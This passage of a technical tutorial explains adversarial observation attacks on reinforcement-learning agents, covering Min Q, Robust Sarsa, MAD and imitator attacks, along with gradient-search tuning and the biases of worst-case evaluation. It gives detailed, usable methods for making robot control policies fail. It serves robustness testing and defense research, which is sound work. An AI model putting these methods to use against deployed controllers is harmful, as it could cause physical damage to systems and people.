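instead of the true function. For the victim's normal action, s + 0.1, this formula gives exactly the right value in every state. Anyone who tested the critic on the victim's ordinary behaviour would find no error. But the learned function puts the best action at s + 0.2 instead of s, so its slope at the normal action has the wrong sign. An attacker using the corrected gradient would lower the observation to 0.9, expecting the value to fall to 1.96, and the true value would rise to 2.00. Checking candidates wouldn't help, because the critic also ranks them in the wrong order.

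This kind of error arises easily because a critic learns mostly from actions close to those the agent takes. Its training penalises inaccurate values at those actions but does not directly penalise an inaccurate slope between them.

Small ripples in the critic cause a different problem, because they can make its gradient nearly useless while barely changing its values. Suppose the critic has learned the true function plus 0.01 sin(100a). Its values are never wrong by more than 0.01, or about half a percent. The true slope at the normal action is −0.2, but the ripple adds anything between −1 and +1, so the sign of the critic's slope can flip when the action changes by 0.03. Checking candidates does help here. The critic's value is between 1.95 and 1.97 at an observation of 1.1, and between 1.98 and 2.00 for the normal action, so comparing values still identifies the harmful observation.

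### The pendulum that would not fall

In the 2020 experiments, the critic attack failed most clearly against a DDPG agent on InvertedPendulum, a version of cart-pole with continuous actions. The attack used the agent's Q critic and the corrected gradient. The observation has only four numbers, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3 in normalised units. The agent scored 1000 in every episode, both with and without the attack.

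The agent was still far from robust, since Robust Sarsa, which uses a newly trained Q network, lowered the agent's reward to 92 with the same budget. Random noise had no effect, and neither did an attack that moves the agent's action as far as possible from its normal one. So the agent could recover from large errors in its actions, and the attacker needed to know which errors would topple the pole.

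The experiment doesn't establish why the original critic guided the attack so poorly. A new Q network trained without Robust Sarsa's penalty on sharp changes also left the reward at 1000, which suggests that the shape of the function mattered more than where the network came from. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single agent, and because the researchers tried several strengths of the penalty and kept the most damaging result.

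The task may also make the critic's gradient unreliable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so with the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, almost every state it visits has a value of about 100. A slightly wrong push loses no reward if the agent can correct it at the next step. The true Q function is then nearly flat around the normal action, and a tiny error in the critic can reverse the gradient.

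Attacks based on the agent's own critic did work against other agents on the same task. One DDPG agent had trained under attack at every step, and its reward dropped from 1000 to 174. Another had been trained to keep its actions steady under perturbation. Its reward dropped to 423, while Robust Sarsa lowered it only to 832. An agent's own critic is therefore sometimes the better guide, but an evaluator can't tell beforehand whether it will be.

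### A network the victim does not need

A trained DDPG or PPO agent uses only its actor to choose actions. The critic is used only in training, so a developer can delete it or keep it private without changing the agent's behaviour. An outside attacker may therefore have no critic to use.

Dependence on the critic is also a problem for an evaluator with full access to the agent. Two agents with identical actors but different critics would behave identically under any given sequence of observations, yet a critic-based attack might defeat one and leave the other unharmed. The test would then make one policy look more robust when the agents differed only in the quality of their critics, which neither policy uses to choose actions. A training method intended to make agents robust could also look more effective than it is if it made the critic's gradients less informative.

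DQN agents are an exception because their Q network also picks their actions and cannot be removed. For agents with a separate actor, Zhang and colleagues argue that a robustness test should not depend on a particular critic. The policy is fixed during the test, so an evaluator can run it, record its actions and rewards, and fit a new Q network to that record. Robust Sarsa builds on this idea.

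## How does Robust Sarsa learn a better value function for the attack?

Robust Sarsa uses the corrected Min Q attack for continuous actions, which minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), but replaces the victim's critic with a new Q network. The attacker trains this network on a record of the victim's behaviour and adds a penalty for sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly. "Robust" refers to this smoothness of the attacker's critic, and the victim may be an undefended agent.

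### Learning values from a frozen policy

Sarsa is an algorithm for estimating action values from experience. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced it under the name Modified Connectionist Q-Learning and tried it on a simulated robot that had to steer itself to a goal. The present name spells out the data that one update needs: state s, action a, reward r, next state s′, next action a′. From each such record, Sarsa computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) and moves Q(s, a) towards it. The gap between the two,

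r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate with one made a step later, when one of the rewards is already known.

Suppose the walking robot earns 1 for each full stride, γ = 0.9, and the Q value of a stride starts at 0. If each update moves the estimate fully to its target, it goes to 1, then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches the true value of 10. If the robot lunges and falls, there is no next action, so the target is just the reward of 1, which is the true value of the lunge.

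Sarsa's target uses a′, the action that the agent actually took next, so Sarsa estimates the value of the policy that the agent is following, as the textbook chapter *Learning to Act* explains. Q-learning, the rule behind DQN, instead uses the target r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), which estimates the return if the agent plays as well as possible from then on. An attacker wants the Sarsa estimate because the victim will keep following its own policy.

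An agent normally uses Sarsa to improve its policy. As it shifts towards actions with higher Q values, the correct Q values change too, so the estimates have to be updated again. The victim's policy is frozen, so its Q function is a fixed target. With a small table of states and actions, the estimates converge to the right values as long as the data keep covering every state-action pair and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, but learning Q values for a fixed policy is still easier than training the victim's own critic while the policy was changing. The method also works for PPO agents, which never had a Q network.

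Zhang and colleagues call the attack "critic-independent", but it still requires access to the victim's policy network. To lower Q(s, π(ŝ)) by gradient steps, the attacker needs to know how the victim's action responds to the observation. An attacker who could alter actions directly, instead of observations, would not need this access. They could train a critic on recorded behaviour alone, then pick the lowest-valued action within reach.

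### What the record leaves out

A record of the victim's behaviour contains evidence only about actions the victim took. If the walking robot never lunges, nothing in the record shows that lunging is bad. This limitation is serious because the attack uses the slope of Q with respect to the action, and measuring that slope requires at least two different actions in similar states.

PPO agents provide some of this variation because they sample their actions randomly around a mean. The code for Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper has an option to turn this randomness off. The example commands use that option for the attack but not for training the critic, so the critic can learn from the small deviations.

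A DDPG actor outputs one action per state. Unless the attacker adds noise while recording, a critic whose output doesn't depend on the action, with Q(s, a) = V(s), fits the recorded data perfectly. Its temporal-difference error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which averages zero by the definition of V. This critic is useless for the attack because it has no slope with respect to the action. If a critic trained on such data does have a useful slope, it must come from how the network generalises between states in which the victim acted differently.

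### The loss function

For a batch of N recorded transitions, Zhang and colleagues minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]² + λ Σᵢ max over â ∈ B(aᵢ) of [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²,

where θ stands for the weights of the new Q network. The first sum is ordinary Sarsa with a neural network. The second looks at the actions close to each recorded one, finds the one whose estimated value differs most from it, and squares the difference. The coefficient λ sets how much this counts.

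B(aᵢ) is a small set of actions around aᵢ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of all actions within 0.05 of aᵢ in every coordinate, when actions are scaled to run from 0 to 1. This set is used only to train the critic and is separate from the attacker's budget, B(s), which limits what the attacker may show the victim. The penalty keeps the state fixed at sᵢ, so the critic's values can still change sharply from one state to another.

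The SA-PPO defence is almost a mirror image of this, since it smooths the victim's policy instead of the attacker's Q function.

### A false dip

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty because they saw that, in critics trained without it, a small change in the action could sharply reduce the estimated value even though the true value had hardly changed.

Suppose the true value of an action a in some state is 5 − 4a², and the victim's current action is 0.1, which has a value of 4.96. Actions within a radius of 0.05 range from 0.05 to 0.15, and their true values fall from 4.99 to 4.91 across that range. The largest change from 4.96 is 0.05, so the penalty for a perfect critic would be 0.05² = 0.0025.

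Now suppose a faulty critic is right at 0.1 but falls steeply just below it, reaches 3.96 at 0.07, and then climbs back to the true curve. The attacker follows the critic's gradient and pushes the action down to 0.07, expecting to lower the victim's value by 1. But the true value at 0.07 is 4.98, so the attack slightly helps the victim. The attacker should have pushed the action up.

The false dip has a depth of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, 400 times the penalty on the true curve. If the victim never took actions near 0.07 in this state, training can remove the dip without increasing the first part of the loss. The penalty on the true curve is so small that a moderate λ barely changes the curve.

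The penalty measures how much Q changes but does not directly measure how steeply, so it does little about small ripples such as the 0.01 sin(100a) in the earlier example. That ripple never changes Q by more than 0.02, so on its own it adds at most 0.0004 to the penalty.

### When λ is too large

A penalty on all changes in Q also flattens real slopes. The effect is easy to calculate when the true value is a straight line with slope β. Suppose that the recorded actions vary around their mean with variance σ², and that the critic fits a line with slope b. Taking the targets as correct, the average squared error of the fit is (β − b)²σ². The largest change within a radius ρ is |b|ρ, so the loss is

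(β − b)²σ² + λb²ρ²,

and the slope that minimises it is

b = β · σ² / (σ² + λρ²).

If σ and ρ are both 0.05, λ = 0.1 preserves 91% of the true slope, λ = 1 preserves half, and λ = 10 preserves 9%. If the recorded actions don't vary, σ is zero and the best slope is zero for any positive λ. This gives the useless critic from the DDPG case, which fits the record perfectly and now also has zero penalty, so an attacker who trained long enough with such data could end up with it.

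With one motor, shrinking the slope does no harm as long as its sign stays the same, because the usual sign-gradient step ignores the size of the gradient. With several motors, the penalty can also change the gradient's direction. For two motors, the largest change in Q is ρ(|b₁| + |b₂|), because the worst nearby action moves both at once. Suppose the true slopes are −4 and −1, the two motors vary independently, and λ = 1 and σ = ρ as before. The loss is then smallest when the critic's slopes are −2 and 0, so the attacker can't use the critic to tell which way to push the second motor.

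The penalty can also smooth away real cliffs, where the true value drops sharply. If the walking robot would topple after a change of 0.03 in its torque, the true value drops from 10 to 1 within the radius, and even a perfect critic incurs a penalty of 81. A false dip of the same size would incur the same penalty. Only the temporal-difference term can preserve the cliff, and only if the record contains falls. A well-trained robot seldom falls, so too large a λ can erase the information that the attack could use to do the victim most harm.

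### Training the critic step by step

The attacker starts with a Q network with random weights and an action radius of zero, and repeats the following steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Run the unattacked victim and record a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′).
2. Compute the squared temporal-difference error of each transition.
3. For each recorded action, compute an upper bound on the largest squared change in Q within the current radius.
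4. Multiply these bounds by λ, add them to the squared errors, and update the weights to lower the total, using a standard optimiser such as Adam.
5. Raise the radius a little, until it reaches its maximum.

At a radius of zero the penalty vanishes, so training begins as ordinary Sarsa. Zhang and colleagues then raise the radius gradually to make the critic smoother. They don't explain the gradual increase. A likely reason is that an untrained network has no learned slopes for the temporal-difference term to preserve, so a strong early penalty could keep the network flat.

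In the published loss, Q appears in both the target and the estimate. Ordinary Sarsa treats the target as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, but the formula doesn't specify whether Robust Sarsa does the same, so whoever implements it has to choose.

Robust Sarsa can also use a second Q network, as in double Q-learning, to make training more stable. A second network is particularly useful in Q-learning because taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high. But Sarsa takes no maximum, and the victim's policy is fixed here. Zhang and colleagues found that a single network was good enough in most settings and usually converged faster.

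Zhang and colleagues say that training the critic takes a few minutes for a PPO agent on the four-legged Ant. They advise checking that the loss on Q has fallen close to zero by the end. A high loss shows that the critic has not learned the victim's values, for example because the learning rate was wrong for the scale of the rewards. But the loss can be close to zero even when Q has the wrong slope between the recorded actions.

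### Bounding the largest change

Step 3 requires the maximum of a neural network's output over a set of nearby actions. Gradient search is awkward here because the squared change and its gradient are both zero at the recorded action, where the search would naturally start. Even from a random starting point, the search may miss a narrow dip in the value function and return too small a maximum. Zhang and colleagues instead use convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the true maximum.

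The method works through the network unit by unit. A ReLU unit takes an input z and outputs max(0, z), so its graph is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. Suppose that, as the action moves within its radius, z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the unit behaves like a straight line and needs no special treatment. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph has a kink, which makes exact maximisation hard. The relaxation replaces the kinked line with a triangle that contains it. The output h may then be any number that satisfies

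h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.05 and u = 0.05, the top edge of the triangle is (z + 0.05)/2. At z = 0 the real unit outputs 0, while the relaxed one may output anything from 0 to 0.025. The triangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and maximising over convex shapes is easy. Since the triangle includes every output of the real unit, the relaxed maximum is never lower than the true maximum.

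A critic with two such units shows how much the choice of relaxation matters. Let d be the change in the action, between −0.05 and 0.05, and suppose that Q changes by

10 · ReLU(d) + 10 · ReLU(−d),

which equals 10|d|. The true maximum is 0.5. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest output of each unit. Each can reach 0.05, so the method gives a bound of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, although the two units are never active together. The top edges of the triangles give a better answer:

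10 · (d + 0.05)/2 + 10 · (−d + 0.05)/2 = 0.5.

The terms in d cancel, and the bound is exact. After squaring, the critic's penalty is 0.25 instead of 1. In a network with several layers, the triangles usually also make the bound somewhat loose.

Loose bounds exaggerate the penalty and flatten the critic more than one would expect from the chosen λ. Interval bounds are also known to make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine them with a pass that propagates linear bounds backwards from the network's output. This is a few times slower than running the network, which is acceptable for networks this small.

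A small bound guarantees that no false dip deeper than the square root of the bound lies within the radius, but only around the states and actions in the batch. An attack can move the victim's action well outside that radius and drive the victim into states that never occur in the record.

### Results with and without the penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by attacking the same victims with a Sarsa critic trained without it. The table shows eight of the 25 comparisons, each with the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes. Reacher is a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, and its rewards are negative. SA-DDPG is the DDPG counterpart of SA-PPO. The two defended agents in the table were themselves trained with convex relaxation.

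| Victim | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2757 ± 604 | 779 ± 33 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2225 ± 1439 | 914 ± 54 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 716 ± 166 | 1036 ± 420 |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | 6241 ± 541 | 4707 ± 1359 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 92 ± 1 |
| DDPG, Ant | 700 ± 305 | 336 ± 283 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 ± 7.2 | −21.7 ± 5.1 |
| SA-DDPG, Walker2d | 3200 ± 1939 | 1986 ± 1993 |

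Robust Sarsa gave the lower reward in 13 of the 15 PPO comparisons. In the 10 DDPG comparisons, it gave the lower reward in six, tied in one and gave the higher reward in three.

The PPO count is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the 13 wins are against agents that were trained under attack and barely worked even when unattacked, with rewards between −113 and 234. If we exclude such agents, Robust Sarsa won seven of nine comparisons. Each of those seven differences is more than six standard errors, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain them.

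Where the penalty weakened the attack, though, most of the differences are too small to mean much. On Walker2d, the ordinary DDPG agent scored 951 without the penalty and 959 with it, and both standard deviations were around 1000. The Reacher difference in the table is borderline, at just under two standard errors. The only clear exception is Humanoid PPO, where the gap of 320 points is about five standard errors. Humanoid has many joints, so the penalty may have suppressed slopes that the attacker needed, as in the example with two motors. But the penalty helped a lot against one of the defended Humanoid agents, so the number of joints can't be the whole explanation.

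This comparison lists the Hopper attack budget as 0.05, while the main results give the same Robust Sarsa rewards for a budget of 0.075. This is probably a misprint, but if the unpenalised attack did use the smaller budget, part of the drop from 2757 to 779 would be due to the difference in budget.

### How much of the gain comes from picking the best critic?

Robust Sarsa also had more chances to succeed, because its reported rewards come from the most damaging of several λ values. Zhang and colleagues describe no equivalent search for the unpenalised critic. It has no λ to vary, but they could have retrained it from different random weights. The lowest of several noisy rewards tends to be lower than a single one, so Robust Sarsa could look stronger even if the penalty did nothing.

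This doubt applies especially to InvertedPendulum because its outcome looks all-or-nothing. Suppose an attack using any one critic, trained with or without the penalty, has a 20% chance of toppling the pole. A single attack then fails 80% of the time, while the best of five fails only 33% of the time. In more than half of such experiments, the single attack would fail and the best of five would succeed, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues reported.

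Code releases from Zhang and colleagues allow a partial check on other tasks. An ordinary PPO agent on Ant scores over 5000 without an attack. They expect the attack to reduce this to below 500 using one critic with the default settings, and to below 300 after a search over settings. The single critic accounts for nearly all of the drop, so the attack doesn't seem to need that search, though the defaults may themselves come from earlier tuning. These figures don't show how much the penalty contributed, because there is no result for an unpenalised critic on this agent.

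DDPG on Ant is more informative, because the unpenalised results are available for comparison. In *SA DDPG*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues expect one default critic to lower the ordinary agent's reward to between 200 and 300. The unpenalised critic lowered it only to 700, so selecting the best of several critics isn't needed to explain the gain. (The paper's figure of 336 is the best of several critics and yet higher than the default one, presumably because critics vary between training runs.) For the defended agent trained with convex relaxation, the reward was 2380 with the unpenalised critic, a little over 2000 with one default critic, and 1820 with the best of several. Selection accounts for at least a third of the drop from 2380 to 1820.

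The penalty probably weakened the attack on Humanoid PPO, where the result is reversed. The reversal is stronger evidence of this because selection gives Robust Sarsa an advantage. If the search covered that agent too, the best of several penalised critics still did worse than a single critic without the penalty.

A cleaner experiment would train the same number of critics with and without the penalty, starting from different random weights, and compare all the results instead of only the lowest. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an agent can fail, since any critic that makes it fail is evidence of a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues (2021) present their lowest rewards as the worst case over hundreds of adversaries, including both Robust Sarsa critics and learned adversaries. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), which tests a later family of defended PPO agents, labels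 its column "Min-RS", presumably for the minimum over several Robust Sarsa attacks.

For that purpose, the search should also include λ = 0, which turns the penalty off. The grid of 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues recommend for DDPG agents only varies λ from 0.1 to 10, so a similar search on the Humanoid PPO agent could miss the unpenalised critic that did more damage.

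## How are the perturbations computed and tuned in practice?

An attacker computes a new false observation at every time step, usually with a short gradient search. Robust Sarsa and the continuous version of Min Q use the same search. Against a DQN agent, the attacker can run this search with the cross-entropy loss in place of Q.

### One attacked time step

With a budget of ε and K search steps, the version that Zhang and colleagues describe works as follows:

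1. Intercept the true state s and normalise it, usually by subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Start the false observation ŝ at s.
3. Run the victim's policy on ŝ to get an action, then run the Q network on that action and the true state s.
4. Compute the gradient of the Q value with respect to ŝ, holding the Q network's state input fixed at s.
5. Keep only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, and move each coordinate of ŝ by ε/K in the opposite direction.
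6. Clip ŝ to the permitted range.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until K steps are complete, then show ŝ to the victim.

In the earlier example of a robot with one motor and two sensor readings, the gradient was (−2, 8). If the readings are an angle of 0.30 radians (average 0.10, standard deviation 0.20) and a speed of 2.5 metres per second (average 2.0, standard deviation 1.0), the normalised state is (1.0, 0.5). With ε = 0.1 and K = 10, each step raises the first number by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. If the gradient keeps its signs, the search ends at (1.1, 0.4), so the victim observes an angle of 0.32 and a speed of 2.4. The victim picks its torque for those readings, but the robot moves from its true angle and speed. At the next time step, the attacker starts again from the new true state.

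Normalisation sets each sensor's error limit in proportion to its usual variation. In this example, the same ε allows an error of 0.02 radians in the angle and 0.1 metres per second in the speed. If two agents use different normalisation factors, the same ε allows different physical errors. For their DDPG experiments, Zhang and colleagues computed the standard deviations from data on the undefended agent when it was not under attack.

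An implementation can easily reintroduce the wrong-state gradient at line 4. The one-step attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by marking the critic's state input as a constant, so the gradient can reach the observation only through the policy. This attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so it scales the gradient to length ε instead of taking signs. For the robot above, it would change the readings by about 0.024 and −0.097, with most of the change in the more sensitive reading. The predicted loss in value is 0.82, compared with 1 for the sign step, which can change both readings by the full 0.1.

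### Step size and local minima

If the search starts from s, K steps of size ε/K can move each coordinate by at most ε, so the search stays within the budget even without clipping. A coordinate moves the full ε only if its gradient never changes sign. If K = 10 and a coordinate takes seven steps up and three down, it ends 0.4ε above its starting value. Increasing K makes the steps smaller but does not increase the maximum distance a coordinate can move.

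A random starting point changes this, because a search that starts at +0.6ε and takes ten steps of ε/10 downwards reaches only −0.4ε, while one that goes upwards leaves the permitted range unless the attacker clips the perturbation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses one random start and ten steps of 2ε/10, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range but makes clipping essential.

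The search follows the local slope, so it can miss a more harmful observation elsewhere in B(s). Suppose that changing one sensor reading has the following effect on the true value of the victim's action:

| Change in the reading | −ε | −0.3ε | 0 | +0.4ε | +ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q of the victim's action in the true state | 4 | 10.2 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

If Q changes steadily between these points, a search from the true reading moves up, because Q falls in that direction, and ends near +0.4ε, where Q is about 9. To reach the point where Q is 4, it would have to cross a small rise in Q. A random start has a 35% chance of landing below −0.3ε, on the better side of the rise. With five random starts, the chance that at least one lands there is 88%. The attacker keeps the result with the lowest final Q(s, π(ŝ)).

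Extra PGD steps help less if they lead to the same perturbation. On their most robust Atari agents, Zhang and colleagues increased untargeted PGD from 10 steps to 50 and found no further drop in reward. Ten steps were apparently enough for that search, but both attacks started from the true observation, so they could have reached the same local optimum.

Search steps may also cancel each other out. The squared distance covered by a series of steps is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the sum of the dot products between every pair. Two steps of length 1 cover a distance of 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies this identity to PGD and reports that the steps keep a steadier direction on networks trained by supervised learning than on networks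 trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained by reinforcement learning can therefore do well against a short attack when the steps keep changing direction. The paper's theorem bounds what a particular series of steps can achieve, so there may still be a harmful observation that the search never reached.

### The flat starting point

When the victim is well trained, the critic's gradient at the victim's normal action is close to zero. This affects Robust Sarsa as well as Min Q, because the new critic that Robust Sarsa trains, if accurate, also has its maximum near that action.

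If the gradient is exactly zero at the start, PGD never changes the observation, and the attacker shows the victim the true state. This follows from the usual definition of PGD, given in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the sign of zero is zero.

If the gradient is tiny, the search still moves, because the sign step ignores the gradient's size, but small errors in the critic may decide the direction. The direction matters if the peak in Q is lopsided. Suppose too little torque makes a robot fall, while too much only slows it down. Both changes lower Q, so if the search starts towards too much torque, the gradient will keep it going that way.

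The gradient can also vanish in the policy network. Many policy networks pass their output through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. Tanh is almost flat near either limit, so small changes in the observation barely change the action there, even if the critic's value changes steeply with the action.

There are several ways to leave a flat start:

- The attacker can start from one or more random points in B(s).
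- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds fresh random noise to the gradient at every step. The noise picks the direction at first, and the gradient takes over once it is large enough.
- The attacker can use a random target action very close to the victim's normal one and steer towards it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* does this in a separate attack that does not use the critic. The resulting gradient is tiny but not zero, and rescaling gives it the full length of the budget.

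An early-stopping rule can make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues stop their search when the changes in Q and in the observation both fall below set thresholds. This saves time once the search has converged, but if the search started where Q is exactly flat, the rule would end it after one step.

### Moving the action as far as possible

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no Q network. It searches for the observation ŝ that most changes the victim's action distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

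For an agent whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this amounts to

ŝ = argmax over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to motors whose actions vary little. If one motor's action has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's has 0.5, a change of 0.1 in the first adds 1 to the objective, while a change of 0.3 in the second adds only 0.36. For a DDPG agent, whose actions are deterministic, Zhang and colleagues set Σ to the identity matrix, which gives the squared distance between the two actions.

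MAD always starts at a point where the gradient is zero, because the distance is smallest when ŝ equals s. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Langevin dynamics, moving ŝ at each step along the sign of the gradient plus noise.

This first random step can decide whether the attack does any harm. For the robot with two readings, the torque rises by 0.5 per unit of the first reading and falls by 2 per unit of the second. If the noise raises both readings by 0.01, the torque falls by 0.015, and the later steps push it down further. After nine more steps without noise, the readings have changed by −0.08 and +0.10, and the torque by −0.24. Each extra unit of torque lowers this victim's value by 4, so the attack has raised the value by about 1. If the noise had instead raised the first reading and lowered the second, the torque would have risen by 0.25 and the value would have fallen by 1.

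The case for MAD rests on a theorem that limits how much value an observation attack can remove. The limit is a constant times the largest total variation distance between the victim's action distributions at s and at any ŝ in B(s). This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An agent whose action distribution barely changes must therefore keep most of its value, but a large change may do no harm. The constant is also very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 19,802, but no attack can remove more than 100, so the limit is useful only when the distance is below about 0.005.

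The noise level is worth checking when reimplementing MAD. The published formula multiplies standard normal noise by √(2/(βη)), where η is the step size and β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β means less noise. For the same kind of search within their SA-PPO training, Zhang and colleagues give β = 10⁻⁵ but call it a temperature. With ε = 0.075 and ten steps, using 10⁻⁵ as β in the formula gives noise of about 5,000, which would overwhelm almost any gradient. If 10⁻⁵ is the temperature, then β is 10⁵ and the noise is about 0.05.

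### Combining MAD with Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues also combine the two attacks. RS+MAD minimises

L(ŝ) = α Q(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ)),

where Q is the Robust Sarsa critic and α lies between 0 and 1. Without added noise, the first step depends only on Q, because the MAD term is flat at the true state. The MAD term then tends to push the action further in whichever direction the critic started it. For the two-reading robot, the critic raises the torque and MAD reinforces the rise, so the attack no longer depends on a lucky first step. If the critic starts in the wrong direction, though, MAD reinforces that too.

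The two terms need to be roughly balanced. Zhang and colleagues say that α is typically close to 1 because Q may be much larger than the MAD term, but this doesn't fit the formula. If Q is 300 and the MAD term is 3, they contribute equally when α is about 0.01. An α close to 1 would make sense if the two weights were swapped, so it's worth checking in the code which term the ratio multiplies.

The size of Q is only a rough guide, because adding 1,000 to every Q value would not change the gradient. The important quantity is how much each term varies within B(s). Zhang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the lowest resulting reward.

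### What the attacker needs

In every attack here, the attacker needs the true state at each time step and must replace the observation before the victim acts. The attacks differ in which networks and recordings the attacker needs.

| Attack | Networks | Recordings made beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Min Q | Victim's policy and Q network (a single network in DQN) | None |
| V-based critic attack | Victim's V network | None |
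| MAD | Victim's policy | None |
| Robust Sarsa and RS+MAD | Victim's policy | Episodes with states, actions and rewards |
| MAD on an imitator | None from the victim | Episodes with states and actions |

An attacker who can only query the policy can estimate its gradients with two queries per input number, as Pan and colleagues did. Hopper has 11 input numbers, so each gradient takes 22 queries and a ten-step search takes 220. Ant has 111, so the same search takes 2,220 queries at every time step of the episode.

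An attacker can avoid these queries by computing the perturbations on an imitator of the victim. In the Snooping attack, which Inkawhich, Chen and Li proposed in 2019, the attacker watches the victim and trains a new network to copy its actions. For their 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 episodes and trained imitators with the same architecture as the victims. They ran MAD on the imitators and fed the resulting observations to the real victims.

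The code notes of Zhang and colleagues describe this imitator attack as usually weaker than attacks with full access, but the results are mixed. On an ordinary PPO agent for Ant, MAD lowered the average reward from 5687 to 1759 with the real policy and to 3668 with an imitator. On the SA-PPO agent for Ant, the imitator version did more damage, with a reward of 4079 compared with 4662 for the real policy. Across the eight PPO and SA-PPO agents in the main comparison, the imitator version gave a lower reward than MAD with the real policy on five, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. Robust Sarsa, with access to the real policy, gave a lower reward than the imitator version on all eight.

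The results for SA-PPO on Ant show that an attack with access to the true gradients does not always find the most harmful perturbation. MAD on the real policy may not have found the largest changes in the action, or those changes may not have been the most damaging.

An imitator replaces only the victim's policy. In principle, an attacker could combine it with a Robust Sarsa critic, which is also learned from recorded behaviour, and attack without access to any of the victim's networks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead replaces the critic with two models learned from demonstrations. One predicts the next observation from the true observation and the imitator's action, and the other scores how unsafe that next observation is. The attacker passes the gradient through both models and the imitator.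 This method needs no recorded rewards, but it scores only the next observation, whereas a critic estimates all future reward.

### Computing time

Each search step runs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and the critic. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a ten-step search takes about as much as 30 forward passes through both networks. This is practical for small networks, such as the PPO policies of Zhang and colleagues, which have two hidden layers of 64 units. When Zhang and colleagues used ten-step Langevin searches during training, the total training time did not grow tenfold, because in many tasks the simulator took most of the time.

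Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 steps for attacks guided by a Q network and 60 for MAD, with a learning rate of 0.05. Their Q-guided searches converge within 10 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a robot that picks an action every 20 milliseconds.

Perturbations to images take more computation to find. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that learn a model of their surroundings from camera images. It treats a multi-step search over every pixel of every frame as too slow for its per-frame computing limit, so it searches a much smaller set of perturbation patterns and shares them across frames. This saves time but may miss the most harmful perturbation. A developer testing an agent in a simulator can usually pause the simulation between frames and run the full search.

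### Searching for the strongest attack

An agent's average reward under one attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case reward. If an attack using one critic lowers the reward to 2000 and an attack using another lowers it to 800, the higher figure reflects the first critic's weakness more than the agent's robustness. Evaluators therefore try many settings and report the lowest reward.

In their 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 Robust Sarsa critics for each victim and reported the most damaging one. The two main settings are the strength of the penalty and the action radius it covers. Each critic takes a few minutes to train, so training all 30 takes a few hours on one machine, or less in parallel. The team also trained 100 to 200 learned adversaries per agent, a much larger job. In their code notes, they describe random noise and the V-based critic attack as too weak for judging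 PPO agents. In the example settings on Ant, an ordinary agent still earns a reward of over 5000 under either attack.

*WMAttack* (2026) automates this kind of search for agents that learn a model of their environment. Each configuration specifies the attack method, the budget ε, the number of steps and restarts, the step-size schedule, the random seed and how to divide computing resources during the test. Comparisons between agents should use the same ε, because a larger B(s) contains every observation in a smaller one, so the worst case can't improve as ε grows.

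Evaluators should also put equal search effort into attacking each agent. If an evaluator tries 30 critics on an ordinary agent and only one on a defended agent, the defended agent may look more robust than it is. Attack settings that work well on one agent may fail on another, so each agent needs its own search.

Reporting the lowest of several noisy averages can introduce a large bias. Suppose all 30 critics are equally strong and lower the agent's reward to 1000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. Over 50 episodes, each average has a standard error of about 71, and the lowest of the 30 will typically be about 855. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the critic on one set of episodes and measuring the agent's reward on a fresh set.

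### Which agent to report

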